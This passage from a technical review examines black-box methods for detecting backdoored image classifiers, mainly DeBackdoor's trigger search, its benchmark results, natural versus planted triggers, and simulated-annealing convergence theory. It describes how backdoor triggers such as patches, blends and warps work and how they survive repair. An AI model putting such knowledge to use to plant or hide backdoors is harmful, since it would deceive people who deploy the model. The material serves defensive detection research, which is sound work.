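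Importance splitting can also get past barriers. In the sliding-square example, positions 2, 3 and 4 score 0.45, 0.43 and 0.47. While the threshold is 0.42, a square at position 2 can move through position 3 to position 4. Once the threshold rises above 0.43, a square at position 2 can no longer take that route. When the threshold passes 0.45, the search replaces any square still at position 2 with a copy of one already at position 4 or beyond. This fails if no square has reached position 4 by then, so the inspector needs enough candidates and enough random changes to keep them varied.

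Splitting saves queries only if there are easier intermediate stages. If the target label's probability stays the same until a patch is almost exactly right, the lower thresholds do not guide the search toward the trigger. This is more likely when the classifier returns only labels, because the first useful threshold is then one image flipped to the target label. If a patch that flips one image is nearly as rare as one that flips them all, splitting is hardly better than guessing.

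REStore can work with raw scores, probabilities or labels alone. Among the black-box detectors that Hwang and Seok list, only AEVA and REStore can work with labels alone, and only REStore of the two reconstructs a trigger. Le Roux and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and faces. They also used the recovered trigger to clean incoming images once the model was deployed.

Kallas (2025) reports in the keynote slides *Backdoors in Artificial Intelligence* that REStore has a true positive rate above 95%, a false positive rate below 3% and a running time of about 50 seconds per model. The slide shows examples with patches, wave patterns and warps but does not specify which models or which type of feedback the figures refer to. The figures are promising, but they may not hold for an inspector with label feedback.

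### A fixed list of polygons and filters

An inspector who knows roughly what triggers look like may not need to search for them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, try a short list of typical triggers and count how often the model confidently returns a wrong label. Their method needs the predicted label and the highest output score, and keeps only the count between queries.

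Zhang and colleagues tested their search on TrojAI, a public collection of clean and backdoored models. Some of the backdoors respond to a single-colour polygon with up to 12 sides, others to a photo filter that changes the colours of the whole image. To narrow the search, they started from known polygon triggers and changed one property at a time. Moving the polygon within certain areas left its success rate at 100%, and changing its shape left the rate between 80% and 100%. Changing its colour or size could reduce the rate to zero.

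They therefore replace every polygon with a square and try nine sizes in random colours, at up to four positions. One random colour exposes a backdoored model 54% of the time. If colours succeed or fail independently, four of them expose it with a probability of

1 − 0.46⁴ ≈ 96%

More colours would catch more backdoored models but also raise more false alarms, and in the paper's tests accuracy fell when more than four were used. If no square produces enough confident errors, the method applies five photo filters to the clean images and counts the confident errors again.

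Zhang and colleagues report running times instead of query counts, but their settings put an upper limit on the number of queries. The models have at most 25 classes with 20 sample images each, so there are at most 500 images. Testing 144 squares (nine sizes, four colours and four positions) on every image takes 72,000 queries, and the five filters add 2,500. This covers all target labels, whereas annealing needs 320,000 queries for a patch search on one label. Each model took about 22 minutes on average on a computer with four graphics processors.

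On 288 models, half of them backdoored, the method had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The method gives each model one of only two scores, so it classified about 90% of them correctly. ABS, a detector with access to the weights, reached 0.91. The 288 models were more varied than those used to test B3D and AEVA, with 23 architectures and some backdoors that affected only one or two source classes. Most errors were clean models flagged as backdoored, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of these contain natural triggers.

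The low number of queries depends on knowledge that an inspector may not have. The five filters on the list were the same five that the attackers had used, so these results do not show how well the method would work on an unfamiliar filter. Zhang and colleagues also chose the number of colours and the thresholds using models they knew to be clean or backdoored. An inspector without such models would have to guess these settings. She could still run the list first, since it takes fewer queries than an annealing search for one label. If a square causes confident errors, she could stamp it on new images and check whether they all receive the same label.

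## How reliably do these searches tell a backdoored model from a clean one?

DeBackdoor separated backdoored models from clean ones almost perfectly in its developers' own tests. This included models with warp triggers, on which B3D and AEVA mostly did no better than guessing. But the models were fairly small, and the search usually had a template that suited the attack. An inspector with a single unfamiliar model must decide which templates to try, how large a patch to allow and what score counts as suspicious. If she chooses poorly, she can miss a backdoor or reject a clean model.

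### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in 2022, had to tell backdoored classifiers from clean ones ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). Popovic and colleagues ran DeBackdoor on the competition's models, which were small convolutional networks for handwritten digits, larger ones for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and vision transformers for German traffic signs. Some triggers were a patch of random pixels, and others were a random pattern blended into the whole image. Popovic and colleagues scored 125 clean and 62 backdoored models for each dataset and kind of trigger.

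These backdoors are hard to recognise from the weights, because training started from a clean model and penalised differences from it. They can therefore evade a detector that checks for unusual weights, but DeBackdoor searches only for a working trigger, which a backdoored model must still have.

The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. DeBackdoor's AUROC was 1.0 in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and trigger. It was 0.9 for patches on digits, where the clean model scored higher in about 775 of the 7,750 pairs of a backdoored and a clean model. DeBackdoor also identified the correct target label for every backdoored model in the other seven combinations, and for 94.4% of those with patches on digits.

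DeBackdoor did better than AEVA, B3D, Neural Cleanse and all 39 competition entries at detecting backdoors, naming their target labels and reconstructing their triggers. The best entry used a classifier trained on the weights of 1,000 models known to be clean or backdoored. The comparison with the entries isn't quite fair, because Popovic and colleagues chose λ, the batch size and the number of steps by testing on part of the same collection, and they don't say whether the final results exclude that part. But tuning three settings leaves little room for overfitting, so this probably doesn't explain much of DeBackdoor's lead.

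### Perfect ranking, missed backdoors

Popovic and colleagues also trained their own models with the WaNet attack, which warps the image, and the LIRA attack, which adds learned noise. They tested all-to-one and all-to-all versions of each attack on three datasets, and DeBackdoor's AUROC was 1.00 in all 12 combinations. On WaNet, AEVA did little better than guessing, and B3D beat chance only on images of digits. Both did better on LIRA, whose backdoors also respond to fixed patterns.

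The table gives the average cASR, in percent, of the triggers that DeBackdoor found:

| | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp search, clean models | 28.8 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| WaNet, all-to-one | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| WaNet, all-to-all | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Noise search, clean models | 15.8 | 10.2 | 16.0 |
| LIRA, all-to-one | 75.0 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| LIRA, all-to-all | 67.8 | 59.3 | 97.5 |

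The standard rule flags a model when its cASR exceeds 95%, but for several of the LIRA rows even the average is well below that. A perfect AUROC means only that every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one, so the inspector still has to find the cutoff that separates them.

The averages show how many backdoors the standard rule must miss. Take the all-to-all LIRA models for traffic signs, which averaged 59.3%. Since the ranking was perfect, each of them scored above 10.2%, the average for clean models. If a share p of them exceeded 95%, the average would be at least

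95p + 10.2(1 − p)

This is at most 59.3 only if p is at most 0.58, so the rule misses at least 42% of these models. The same calculation gives at least 34% for the all-to-all models on CIFAR-10 and 25% for the all-to-one models.

Popovic and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that a template that only approximates the trigger lowers the scores of both clean and backdoored models, and they suggest lowering the threshold in such cases. The right threshold depends on the template. A cASR of 50% is unremarkable in a warp search on a digit classifier, where clean models average 48.1%, but would be very suspicious in a noise search, where they average 16.0%.

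An inspector with one model doesn't know these averages for her kind of classifier. She could run the same search on other classifiers she trusts, if she has any. She could also look for a label that stands out from the others in her model, but then she would again have to assume that most labels are clean, which Popovic and colleagues wanted to avoid.

### Comparison with detectors that use the weights

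Popovic and colleagues compared DeBackdoor with six detectors that work under easier conditions, most of them with access to the weights. FreeEagle, which needs no images, was the strongest of these on average. For each class, it uses gradient descent to construct artificial activations inside the network, then looks for a class that behaves abnormally.

The table shows the percentage of backdoored models that each method detected, with DeBackdoor first and FreeEagle second. The filter inverted the colours of digits and made colour images look like old photographs.

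| | All-to-one: patch | All-to-one: blend | All-to-one: filter | One-to-one: patch | One-to-one: blend | One-to-one: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 / 98 | 90 / 73 | 100 / 85 | 88 / 71 | 97 / 72 | 100 / 74 |
| Traffic signs | 100 / 99 | 98 / 99 | 96 / 100 | 100 / 89 | 76 / 76 | 74 / 84 |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 100 / 99 | 100 / 86 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 74 | 100 / 73 | 100 / 78 |
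| Digits | 100 / 97 | 100 / 81 | 97 / 79 | 100 / 78 | 97 / 70 | 100 / 72 |

DeBackdoor had or tied for the highest detection rate in 20 of the 24 cells. It wrongly flagged at most 4% of clean models in any cell, and FreeEagle at most 5%. Most of the figures for the other detectors come from the study that introduced FreeEagle. Popovic and colleagues trained their own models with that study's code, so a gap of a few points may come from differences between the models. The gaps of 20 points or more for one-to-one backdoors are too large to dismiss for that reason.

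The weakest results are for one-to-one backdoors in traffic sign models, where DeBackdoor missed about a quarter of those with blended or filter triggers. The filter misses may be due to the template. Popovic and colleagues do not describe one for filters, and they may have used the blended template, which can only roughly imitate a change of colour.

The number of classes may also matter. A full search for a one-to-one backdoor in a traffic sign model with 43 classes covers 1,806 pairs of source and target class. If each pair in a clean model independently had a 0.1% chance of producing a high score by accident, 84% of clean models would have at least one such pair, compared with 4% if the search covered only the 43 target classes. To avoid these false alarms, the inspector would have to raise the threshold and would miss more backdoors. But DeBackdoor found every one-to-one patch in the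 same kind of model, so the number of pairs can't be the whole explanation.

No method in the comparison has a false alarm rate above 5%, which suggests that the researchers set the thresholds using models they knew to be clean. An inspector without such models may do worse. When backdoors are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate is low. Suppose 100 of 10,000 models in a public repository have a backdoor, and a detector flags 74% of those and 4% of the clean models. It would flag 74 backdoored models and 396 clean ones, so 16% of its alarms would be right.

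### Why did DeBackdoor do better?

Popovic and colleagues say DeBackdoor outperforms B3D and AEVA because it uses annealing and a smooth objective. When they made the objective, cASR, less smooth by raising λ, detection became clearly worse. Smoothness may therefore explain why DeBackdoor outperforms AEVA, but not why it outperforms B3D, whose objective is also smooth. They did not compare annealing with hill climbing.

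The trigger template could explain most of the difference on WaNet. DeBackdoor searched for warps, while B3D searched for a mask and a pattern, which cannot reproduce a warp. In the all-to-all tests, B3D and AEVA also used the wrong decision rule, which looks for one label that differs from the rest.

The all-to-one LIRA models allow a fairer comparison, since a fixed pattern can activate their backdoors. Popovic and colleagues say that B3D and AEVA got stuck in local optima on these models. But B3D also penalises mask size, which disadvantages faint patterns that cover the whole image. A mask with a value of 0.1 at each of 1,024 pixels has a size of 102, compared with 16 for a solid 4-by-4-pixel square.

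The missing comparison with hill climbing would help separate these explanations. So would an experiment that gave B3D the warp template and let it adjust a distribution over the 18 to 72 numbers that define the grid. If B3D then found the warps, that would show that the choice of template mattered more than the choice of search method.

### The search depends on its templates

Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software, which scans for known kinds of threat and can miss a new one until someone adds a description of it. In the WaNet tests, the search had a very close description of the trigger, because it tried exactly the grid sizes that the attack used. The perfect results therefore show how well the search can work when the inspector knows how the attacker builds triggers. The LIRA results are a better guide to how well it works without that knowledge, because the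 template matched those triggers only roughly.

The template doesn't always have to match the planted trigger. The patch template was enough to detect two newer attacks, one that plants patches in different positions in several models and one that uses a second network to generate many patches for the same model.

In another test, the trigger was a green meadow. The backdoored models classified rams correctly except in a meadow, where they returned the attacker's label. DeBackdoor detected all of these models and flagged no clean ones, while FreeEagle detected 62% and the other detectors at most 31%. None of the four templates describes a meadow, so DeBackdoor probably found another pattern that had the same effect. Popovic and colleagues don't say what it was or which template produced it, which makes it hard to know whether the result would hold for other objects or backgrounds.

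An inspector who doesn't know the kind of trigger can try all four templates in turn. With 32 images, and 1,000 steps for each of the four warp grids, this takes 800,000 queries per label:

| Template | Steps | Queries per label |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 10,000 | 320,000 |
| Blend | 10,000 | 320,000 |
| Warp, four grid sizes | 4,000 | 128,000 |
| Learned noise | 1,000 | 32,000 |

Searching all 43 traffic signs takes 34.4 million queries, or about four days at 10 milliseconds per query. Each added template also increases the chance that some pattern will work on a clean model.

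### When a clean model looks backdoored

DeBackdoor's weaker result for patches on digits came from false alarms. The patches in the competition measured up to 10 by 10 pixels on 28 by 28 digit images, so the largest covered 13% of the image and could hide or redraw much of the digit. In clean models, the search found patches mostly in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and the attack success rate (ASR) approached 100% with large patches.

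All the wrongly named target labels were the digit 8. Many digits need only a few extra strokes to look like an 8. To turn a 3 into an 8, for example, a patch has to close the two gaps on the left. Popovic and colleagues found a similar pattern in other datasets, where searches on clean models kept returning to class 75 in CIFAR-100 and class 11 among the traffic signs. The ranking was still correct, because no patch worked as well on the clean models as on the backdoored ones.

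The inspector therefore has to limit the patch size without knowing how large the trigger is. She may miss a large trigger if she allows only small patches, but almost any classifier will look backdoored if patches can cover half the image. A limit that works for one kind of image may be wrong for another. Patches of 10 by 10 pixels caused false alarms on digits but not on the 32-by-32 photographs of CIFAR-10, which are more complex and only slightly larger.

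She could repeat the search with several limits on patch size and note the smallest limit that lets her force each label. If a patch of 3 by 3 pixels can force one label and all the others need 12 by 12, that label would be suspicious. Neural Cleanse uses the same reasoning, and this method shares its weakness when many labels have backdoors. Each additional limit also requires another full search.

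Some model owners plant a trigger for a legitimate reason, as a watermark that proves ownership if someone copies the model. They train the model to return a certain label when an image contains a secret pattern. DeBackdoor may detect this pattern because the watermark works the same way as a backdoor. The owner could explain the pattern, but the inspector would still have to decide whether to use a model that anyone who learns the pattern can manipulate.

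### A working pattern does not prove that someone planted it

A pattern is a backdoor if someone deliberately trained the model to respond to it, but queries reveal only how the model behaves now. Suppose an inspector finds a small yellow patch that makes a classifier label nearly every sign as a speed limit. An attacker may have put yellow patches in the training data, or the speed limit signs in the training photographs may happen to have had yellow stickers on them. The classifier would give the same answers to her queries in either case.

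Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, call the second kind of weakness a "natural Trojan". Their example is a model that has learned to associate cows with grass because most of its pictures of cows had grassy backgrounds. They warn that attackers may be able to exploit such weaknesses just like planted triggers. The distinction may therefore matter little when deciding whether to use the model, though it matters a great deal if the inspector wants to accuse the vendor of sabotage.

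When Popovic and colleagues describe their goal, they treat any trigger with a high attack success rate as a vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. But when they measure false alarms, they count every flag DeBackdoor raises on a clean model as an error, even though some of those models may have had weaknesses that a buyer would want to know about.

An inspector with access to the network's activations can look for signs that a trigger is natural. Reese and colleagues describe Ex-Ray, a method that first identifies what distinguishes two classes. It looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of the two classes, also swap the images' labels. If two people differed only in their noses, for instance, these neurons would respond to the nose.

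Ex-Ray then makes the same comparison between clean images of one class and those images with the recovered trigger added. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the trigger resembles the ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. This check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of ABS by 17% to 41%.

An inspector who can only query the model cannot swap activations, but she could try the recovered trigger on a different classifier for the same task. If it also works there, it probably exploits ordinary features of the target class, unless both models have the same backdoor. If it fails, she learns less, because natural triggers may also be specific to one model. In the experiments by Croce and colleagues, patches designed on one clean network rarely worked on another.

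### Alternative triggers

A pattern found in a backdoored model may also differ from the planted one. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that planting one trigger makes a model respond to many others. They tested four attacks on two architectures and three datasets. For each model, they averaged a late layer's activations separately over clean and triggered images, and treated the difference as the "backdoor direction". They then altered each clean image in up to 200 small steps to raise the target label's probability and move the activations in this direction.

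Models with a patch backdoor gave the altered images the target label 89% to 99.8% of the time, although no colour value had changed by more than 32 of 255 levels. An inspector with only queries could not use the method, because it requires gradients and the planted trigger. It also produces a different change for every image, and Abad and colleagues leave the search for a single alternative pattern that works on all images to future work.

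The results are less conclusive than they look, because Abad and colleagues do not report running the same kind of attack on clean models. They did test the planted triggers on clean models, where the triggers worked no better than chance. But in one of their backdoored CIFAR-10 models, an ordinary adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor direction also produced the target label on 98% of images, with changes of at most 8 levels. Lapid and colleagues showed that small changes can fool clean classifiers too, although their attacks counted any wrong label as a success.

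Abad and colleagues agree that a high success rate alone does not show that an attack used the backdoor, so they added the direction. But the direction also points towards the target label, and in one part of their argument they define the backdoor region as all activations that lead to that label. That region would also include genuine images of the target class. To show that the backdoor itself makes alternative triggers possible, they would need to run a matching attack on clean models and find that it works less well.

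In DeBackdoor's tests on CIFAR-10, a single fixed pattern reached an average cASR of 75.0% in models with a LIRA backdoor, compared with 15.8% in clean models. The search was the same in both cases, so the backdoor must account for most of the difference.

When Abad and colleagues altered images to produce any wrong label, the models seldom output the backdoor's target label. In one model with a WaNet backdoor, it came up only 1% of the time. An inspector therefore can't reliably find the target by counting which wrong labels appear most often when images are altered, and has to search for each label separately.

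Suppose she reports a trigger, and the vendor returns a model that no longer responds to it. Abad and colleagues applied two existing repair methods to backdoored CIFAR-10 models. The planted triggers' ASR fell to between 8% and 21%, but new alterations still produced the target label on 63% to 87% of images. Without results for clean models, we can't tell how much of this comes from the original backdoor. Even so, she should run the whole search again instead of only checking the old trigger.

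### What TrojAI found, and what happens with larger models

Trigger inversion has had a longer and more independent test in TrojAI, a programme the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019. Research teams submitted detectors, and separate teams evaluated them on models the researchers had not seen. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. Methods that look for unusual statistics in the weights were much faster but became less effective on large models.

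This supports the idea of searching for a working trigger, but not the claim that queries alone are enough. The image detectors that Reese and colleagues describe generally use gradients, and some also learn from collections of clean and backdoored models. One, TopoTrigger, reconstructs several different triggers for each model and passes their shapes, colours and success rates to a second network, which classifies the model as backdoored or clean. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example models.

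K-Arm, another TrojAI method, could help an inspector save queries by switching between labels instead of finishing the search for one before starting the next. After working on one label for a while, it chooses which label to continue with based on how small each label's trigger already is and how quickly it is shrinking. The choice is partly random, so a label that starts slowly can still be picked later. In one model, the target label's trigger remained larger than many others until the fifth round, but K-Arm eventually identified it. K-Arm's scans took 62% to 99% less time than those of Neural Cleanse and ABS.

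The rule for choosing labels needs only the progress of each search, which an inspector can measure with queries. If the savings carried over in full, a patch search on 43 traffic signs would take between 140,000 and 5.2 million queries instead of 13.8 million. The savings would probably be smaller with annealing, because early in the search the temperature is high and a label's score is a poor predictor of how well its trigger will eventually work.

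Such savings would matter most for models with many classes. DeBackdoor's most demanding test images came from ImageNet, but the models had to distinguish only 20 classes. A patch search with the same settings on a classifier with all 1,000 classes of the standard ImageNet benchmark would take 320 million queries, or 37 days at 10 milliseconds each. More labels would also make false alarms more likely. If each label in a clean model had a 0.1% chance of producing a high score, independently of the others, the search would wrongly flag 1% of clean models with ten classes and 63% of those with 1,000.

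## What do the convergence theorems for simulated annealing guarantee?

Popovic and colleagues chose simulated annealing partly because, they write, it is guaranteed to converge even when there are many local optima, and can reach the best candidate given enough iterations. Theorems do guarantee convergence, but for infinitely long searches that cool extremely slowly, and DeBackdoor's temperature schedule does not meet their condition. Theorems about runs of fixed length are more relevant, but an inspector cannot use them to calculate how many queries a search needs.

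### Equilibrium at a fixed temperature

At a fixed temperature, annealing is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here, the states are the candidate triggers.

Take the white square that slides along the bottom of the image, with six positions. At each step, the search proposes the position to the left or to the right with equal probability and applies the Metropolis rule. At either end, it stays where it is if the proposal would take it off the edge. If the temperature T never changes, the share of time that the search spends at each position x settles down to

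π(x) = exp(score(x)/T) / Z

wherever the search started. Z is the sum of exp(score/T) over all positions, which makes the shares add up to 1. This is the equilibrium distribution:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Share at T = 1 | 15.4% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 16.2% | 17.8% | 19.1% |
| Share at T = 0.1 | 5.8% | 7.8% | 6.4% | 9.5% | 23.4% | 47.1% |
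| Share at T = 0.02 | 0.003% | 0.01% | 0.004% | 0.03% | 2.9% | 97.0% |

The shares stay constant because the search moves between any two neighbouring positions equally often in each direction. At T = 0.1, the search spends 47.1% of its steps at position 6. It proposes position 5 on half of those steps and accepts the loss of 0.07 with probability exp(−0.7), or 50%, so 11.7% of all steps go from 6 to 5. It spends 23.4% of its steps at position 5, proposes position 6 on half of those and always accepts, so 11.7% of all steps go from 5 to 6.

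As the temperature falls towards zero, the share of its time that the search spends on the best candidate rises towards 100%. The more poor candidates there are, the lower the temperature must be for the best one to dominate. Suppose one patch in a million scores 0.9 and all the others score 0.5. At T = 0.05, the good patch is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as any other single patch, but there are a million others, so the search spends only 0.3% of its time there. At T = 0.02, the good patch is e²⁰ times as likely as any other, and the search spends 99.8% of its time there.

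A search that started out this cold would take a very long time to reach equilibrium, because it would hardly ever cross a barrier. At T = 0.02, it accepts a loss of 0.2 once in 22,000 attempts on average, and at T = 0.01 once in 485 million. Annealing therefore starts at a high temperature, where the search crosses barriers easily, and then cools. If it cools slowly enough, the search stays close to equilibrium throughout and ends at the best candidate.

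### How slowly the temperature has to fall

Geman and Geman (1984), in *Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images*, proved that a schedule in which the temperature falls in proportion to 1/ln k, where k is the step number, is slow enough if the constant in front is large enough. Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, found the exact condition. For each local optimum that is not the best candidate, take the smallest loss that the search must accept to reach something better, and let d be the largest of these barriers. If the temperature tends to zero, the probability that the search is at a best candidate tends to 1 exactly when

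exp(−d/T₁) + exp(−d/T₂) + exp(−d/T₃) + … = ∞

where Tₖ is the temperature at step k. The theorem assumes a finite number of candidates. The moves must also connect every candidate to every other, and the search must be able to go back the way it came without accepting worse scores than on the way out. A patch search meets these requirements if it can undo each of its changes.

The term exp(−d/Tₖ) is roughly the chance that a search caught behind the largest barrier escapes at step k, apart from a factor for how often it proposes the right moves. The sum is therefore roughly the expected number of escapes. If it is infinite, the search keeps escaping every trap, but if it is finite, the search has some chance of entering a trap and never leaving.

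For the logarithmic schedule T = c/ln(k + 1), the terms are (k + 1) to the power −d/c, and their sum is infinite exactly when c is at least d. With a barrier of 0.2 and c = 0.2, the search reaches a temperature of 0.01 when

ln(k + 1) = 0.2/0.01 = 20

or after 485 million steps. With 32 images, that takes 15.5 billion queries for a single target label. At the speed that Popovic and colleagues report for patches on CIFAR-10, it would take 37 days on their graphics processor, and at 10 milliseconds per query almost five years. If the barrier were 0.4 and the inspector set c to match, reaching the same temperature would take 2.4 × 10¹⁷ steps.

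She does not know the barrier, so she would have to guess it. If she assumed 0.1 when it was really 0.2, the terms would be 1/(k + 1)², which add up to only 0.64, and the guarantee would fail. The search would still take about 22,000 steps to cool to 0.01.

A shorter run with the safe schedule would not help her either. After 10,000 steps with c = 0.2, the temperature is still 0.022 and the search accepts a loss of 0.02 about 40% of the time, so the run may well end on a candidate that the search would soon have left. Robini and Reissman (2011), in *On simulated annealing with temperature-dependent energy and temperature-dependent communication*, consider logarithmic cooling inefficient for most practical problems for this reason. A constant large enough for the theorem keeps the search too hot throughout any run of reasonable length, while a practical constant leaves it stuck in poor local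 optima.

### DeBackdoor cools too fast for the theorem

DeBackdoor's schedule is designed for a fixed number of steps, s, and reaches zero at the last one. To apply Hajek's condition, let s grow without limit, which leaves

T = ε/(k + ε)

Each term of the sum is then exp(−d)·exp(−dk/ε). Every term is smaller than the one before by the same factor, so this is a geometric series, with the sum

exp(−d) / (exp(d/ε) − 1)

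This sum is finite for every barrier above zero and every value of ε, so the condition always fails. For d = 0.2 and ε = 100, the value used earlier, the sum is 409. The first 2,000 steps contribute 98% of it, and all the steps after the 5,000th add only 0.02. A search still trapped behind such a barrier after 5,000 steps would probably never escape.

The version with a fixed number of steps is slightly colder throughout, so its sum is even smaller. Hajek's theorem doesn't guarantee that DeBackdoor will find a trigger. A search can still easily find one in the first few thousand steps, and most of the barriers it meets may be low.

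Popovic and colleagues suggest running more steps on harder problems. If the inspector raises s from 10,000 to 100,000 but keeps ε at 100, she mostly adds steps at temperatures too low for crossing barriers. If she also raises ε to 1,000, the search takes ten times as many steps at every temperature and so gets ten times as many chances to cross each barrier.

### The works cited for the guarantee

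The March 2025 version of the DeBackdoor paper cites three works to support the convergence of simulated annealing. *Seeded region growing*, by Adams and Bischof, describes a way to divide an image into regions and is presumably cited by mistake. *Understanding the Metropolis-Hastings Algorithm*, by Chib and Greenberg, introduces sampling from a fixed distribution. It covers the theory of equilibrium at one temperature but not what happens when the temperature falls.

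The third, Bélisle's (1992) *Convergence theorems for a class of simulated annealing algorithms on ℝ*, does concern annealing. It studies the minimisation of a continuous function when the proposals have a density that is "uniformly bounded away from 0". Every proposal then has at least some minimum chance of landing in any given region of the search space, however far away, so the search can always jump across a barrier instead of climbing over it.

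Each DeBackdoor proposal, by contrast, makes a single change to the current patch, so nearly all other patches have no chance of being proposed next. Its masks are also binary, while Bélisle's candidates vary continuously.

An inspector could meet the assumption, at least for the colours of a patch, by replacing the current patch with a completely random one in 1% of her proposals. But if one patch in a million works, each step is then guaranteed only a one in 100 million chance of proposing a working patch. The guaranteed rate is a hundred times slower than drawing patches at random. The other 99% of proposals may improve on this, but the theorem does not measure by how much.

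### Runs of a fixed length

Hajek's theorem covers searches that never end, but an inspector has a fixed number of queries. In *Rough Large Deviation Estimates for Simulated Annealing*, Catoni (1992) derived bounds for runs of limited length, where the cooling schedule may depend on the number of steps. He showed that an exponential schedule, which multiplies the temperature by the same factor at every step, can come close to the best possible result. For example, cooling from 1 to 0.001 requires a factor of 0.99931 over 10,000 steps, or 0.999931 over 100,000.

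An exponential schedule that continued forever would fail Hajek's condition even more clearly than DeBackdoor's does. But fast cooling is not a mistake in itself, because a search with a limited number of steps has to cool before they run out. A schedule that meets Hajek's condition may still leave the temperature far too high at that point.

Catoni also found out how quickly the chance of failure can fall as the run gets longer. It depends on a number he calls the difficulty, D. For each candidate that is not the best, divide the loss that the search must accept on the way to the best candidate by the difference between the two candidates' scores. D is the largest of these ratios. As Robini and Reissman explain, the chance that a run of n steps ends somewhere other than at a best candidate can fall no faster than about

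n^(−1/D)

To make failure ten times less likely, the inspector therefore has to multiply the number of steps by about 10^D. The table shows this for the sliding square and for two invented searches, each with a single trap that determines D:

| | Barrier | Shortfall from best score | D | Steps for a tenth of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square, position 2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 1.3 times as many |
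| Deep trap with a poor score | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 3.2 times as many |
| Deep trap with a good score | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 10,000 times as many |

The two deep traps have the same barrier, but the one with the good score causes far more trouble. The search can leave it only at a temperature where it occasionally accepts losses of 0.2. At that temperature, a score difference of 0.05 hardly matters, so the search spends nearly as much time in the trap as at the best candidate.

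An inspector may not mind ending in a trap like this. If the best trigger has an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% and the one in the trap has 96%, either is enough to reject the model. Robini and Reissman quote a later theorem by Catoni that is closer to what she wants, because it covers the chance of ending within a chosen distance of the best score. However, its bound uses the same D, calculated over all the traps, including those she would accept, so it probably understates her chance of finding a good enough trigger.

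She cannot use these results to work out how many steps to run. She cannot calculate D without knowing the scores of all the candidates, and the formula describes only how the failure rate changes over long runs, leaving out constant factors that may be large. The results also don't cover DeBackdoor's schedule, which is not exponential, but they support its general approach of fixing the number of steps first and then cooling faster than a logarithmic schedule.

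Robini and Reissman's main contribution is a theorem showing that annealing can get arbitrarily close to the best possible exponent, 1/D, even when both the objective and the moves change during the run. The objective only has to approach the intended one for every candidate as the temperature falls. For the moves, it is enough that the final set connects all the candidates, that the search can undo each move and can also stay where it is, and that the set of possible moves stops changing at low temperatures.

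An inspector could use this freedom to start with a small λ, which makes cASR change gently, and raise it during the run so that the score comes closer to ASR. She could also begin by changing many pixels at once and end by changing one at a time, much as the random search for patches does. In the theorem, the temperature falls exponentially in stages and stays constant within each one. The theorem covers only the long-run rate, so it is an open question whether any of these changes would find triggers with fewer queries.

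### Scores measured on a few images

The theorems of Hajek and Catoni assume that the search uses each candidate's exact score. DeBackdoor estimates its score, cASR, from 32 images, and how this affects the guarantees depends on whether it uses the same 32 images throughout the search.

If they are, the score has no random error, and the theorems apply unchanged. But slower cooling would not stop the search from favouring triggers that happen to suit those 32 images, because even a perfect search would return the trigger that works best on them.

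If the inspector draws new images at every step, each comparison between two candidates contains a random error. Suppose the difference between their scores varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging over 32 images reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.018. A candidate that is worse by 0.02 will still look better in about 13% of comparisons, and the search will accept it in those cases even at a temperature of zero. The error acts like a temperature that never falls, so the search can't settle on the best candidate.

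To make the error negligible, she would have to reduce it faster than the temperature. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, so cooling from 0.1 to 0.01 would require at least a hundred times as many images per step. Keeping the same images and relying on the final test with new ones is more practical.

A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of images she needs for that test. If she measures a success rate on r images drawn independently, the chance that it differs from the true rate by η or more is at most

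2·exp(−2rη²)

With 200 new images, the measured ASR is within 9.6 percentage points of the true one with at least 95% probability.

This does not apply to the images that guided the search, for which she would need a bound that holds for every candidate at once. With N candidates, the total chance of error is at most N times the chance for one. For the 460,800 black-and-white patches of 3 by 3 pixels, 32 images then guarantee only that each measured ASR is within 51 points of the true one, and 93 images would reduce this to 30 points. The number of images needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 256 levels per colour value there are about 10⁶⁸ patches of this size, and 890 images would be enough for the same 30 points. These are worst-case figures, and the actual error will usually be smaller, but testing one final trigger to within 30 points takes only 21 new images.

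### Random sampling also succeeds eventually

A guarantee of eventual success does not set annealing apart from much simpler methods. Suppose the inspector draws patches at random, each independently of the others, and a share ρ of all patches works. The chance that L patches all fail is

(1 − ρ)^L ≤ exp(−ρL)

which tends to zero as L grows, with no temperature and no condition on barriers. Repeated hill climbing from random starting points succeeds eventually too, because sooner or later it will start at a working patch. Popovic and colleagues write that hill climbing has no guarantee like annealing's, which is true only of a single climb.

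Hwang and Seok turned the argument for random sampling into a bound on the number of queries. The inspector tests each patch on r images and returns one whose measured ASR reaches a threshold τ. Every patch must have a true ASR at least η above or below the threshold, since otherwise no fixed number of images could reliably tell good from bad. The procedure can then fail in two ways: she may draw no working patch, or she may misjudge at least one of the patches she draws. Adding up the probabilities gives

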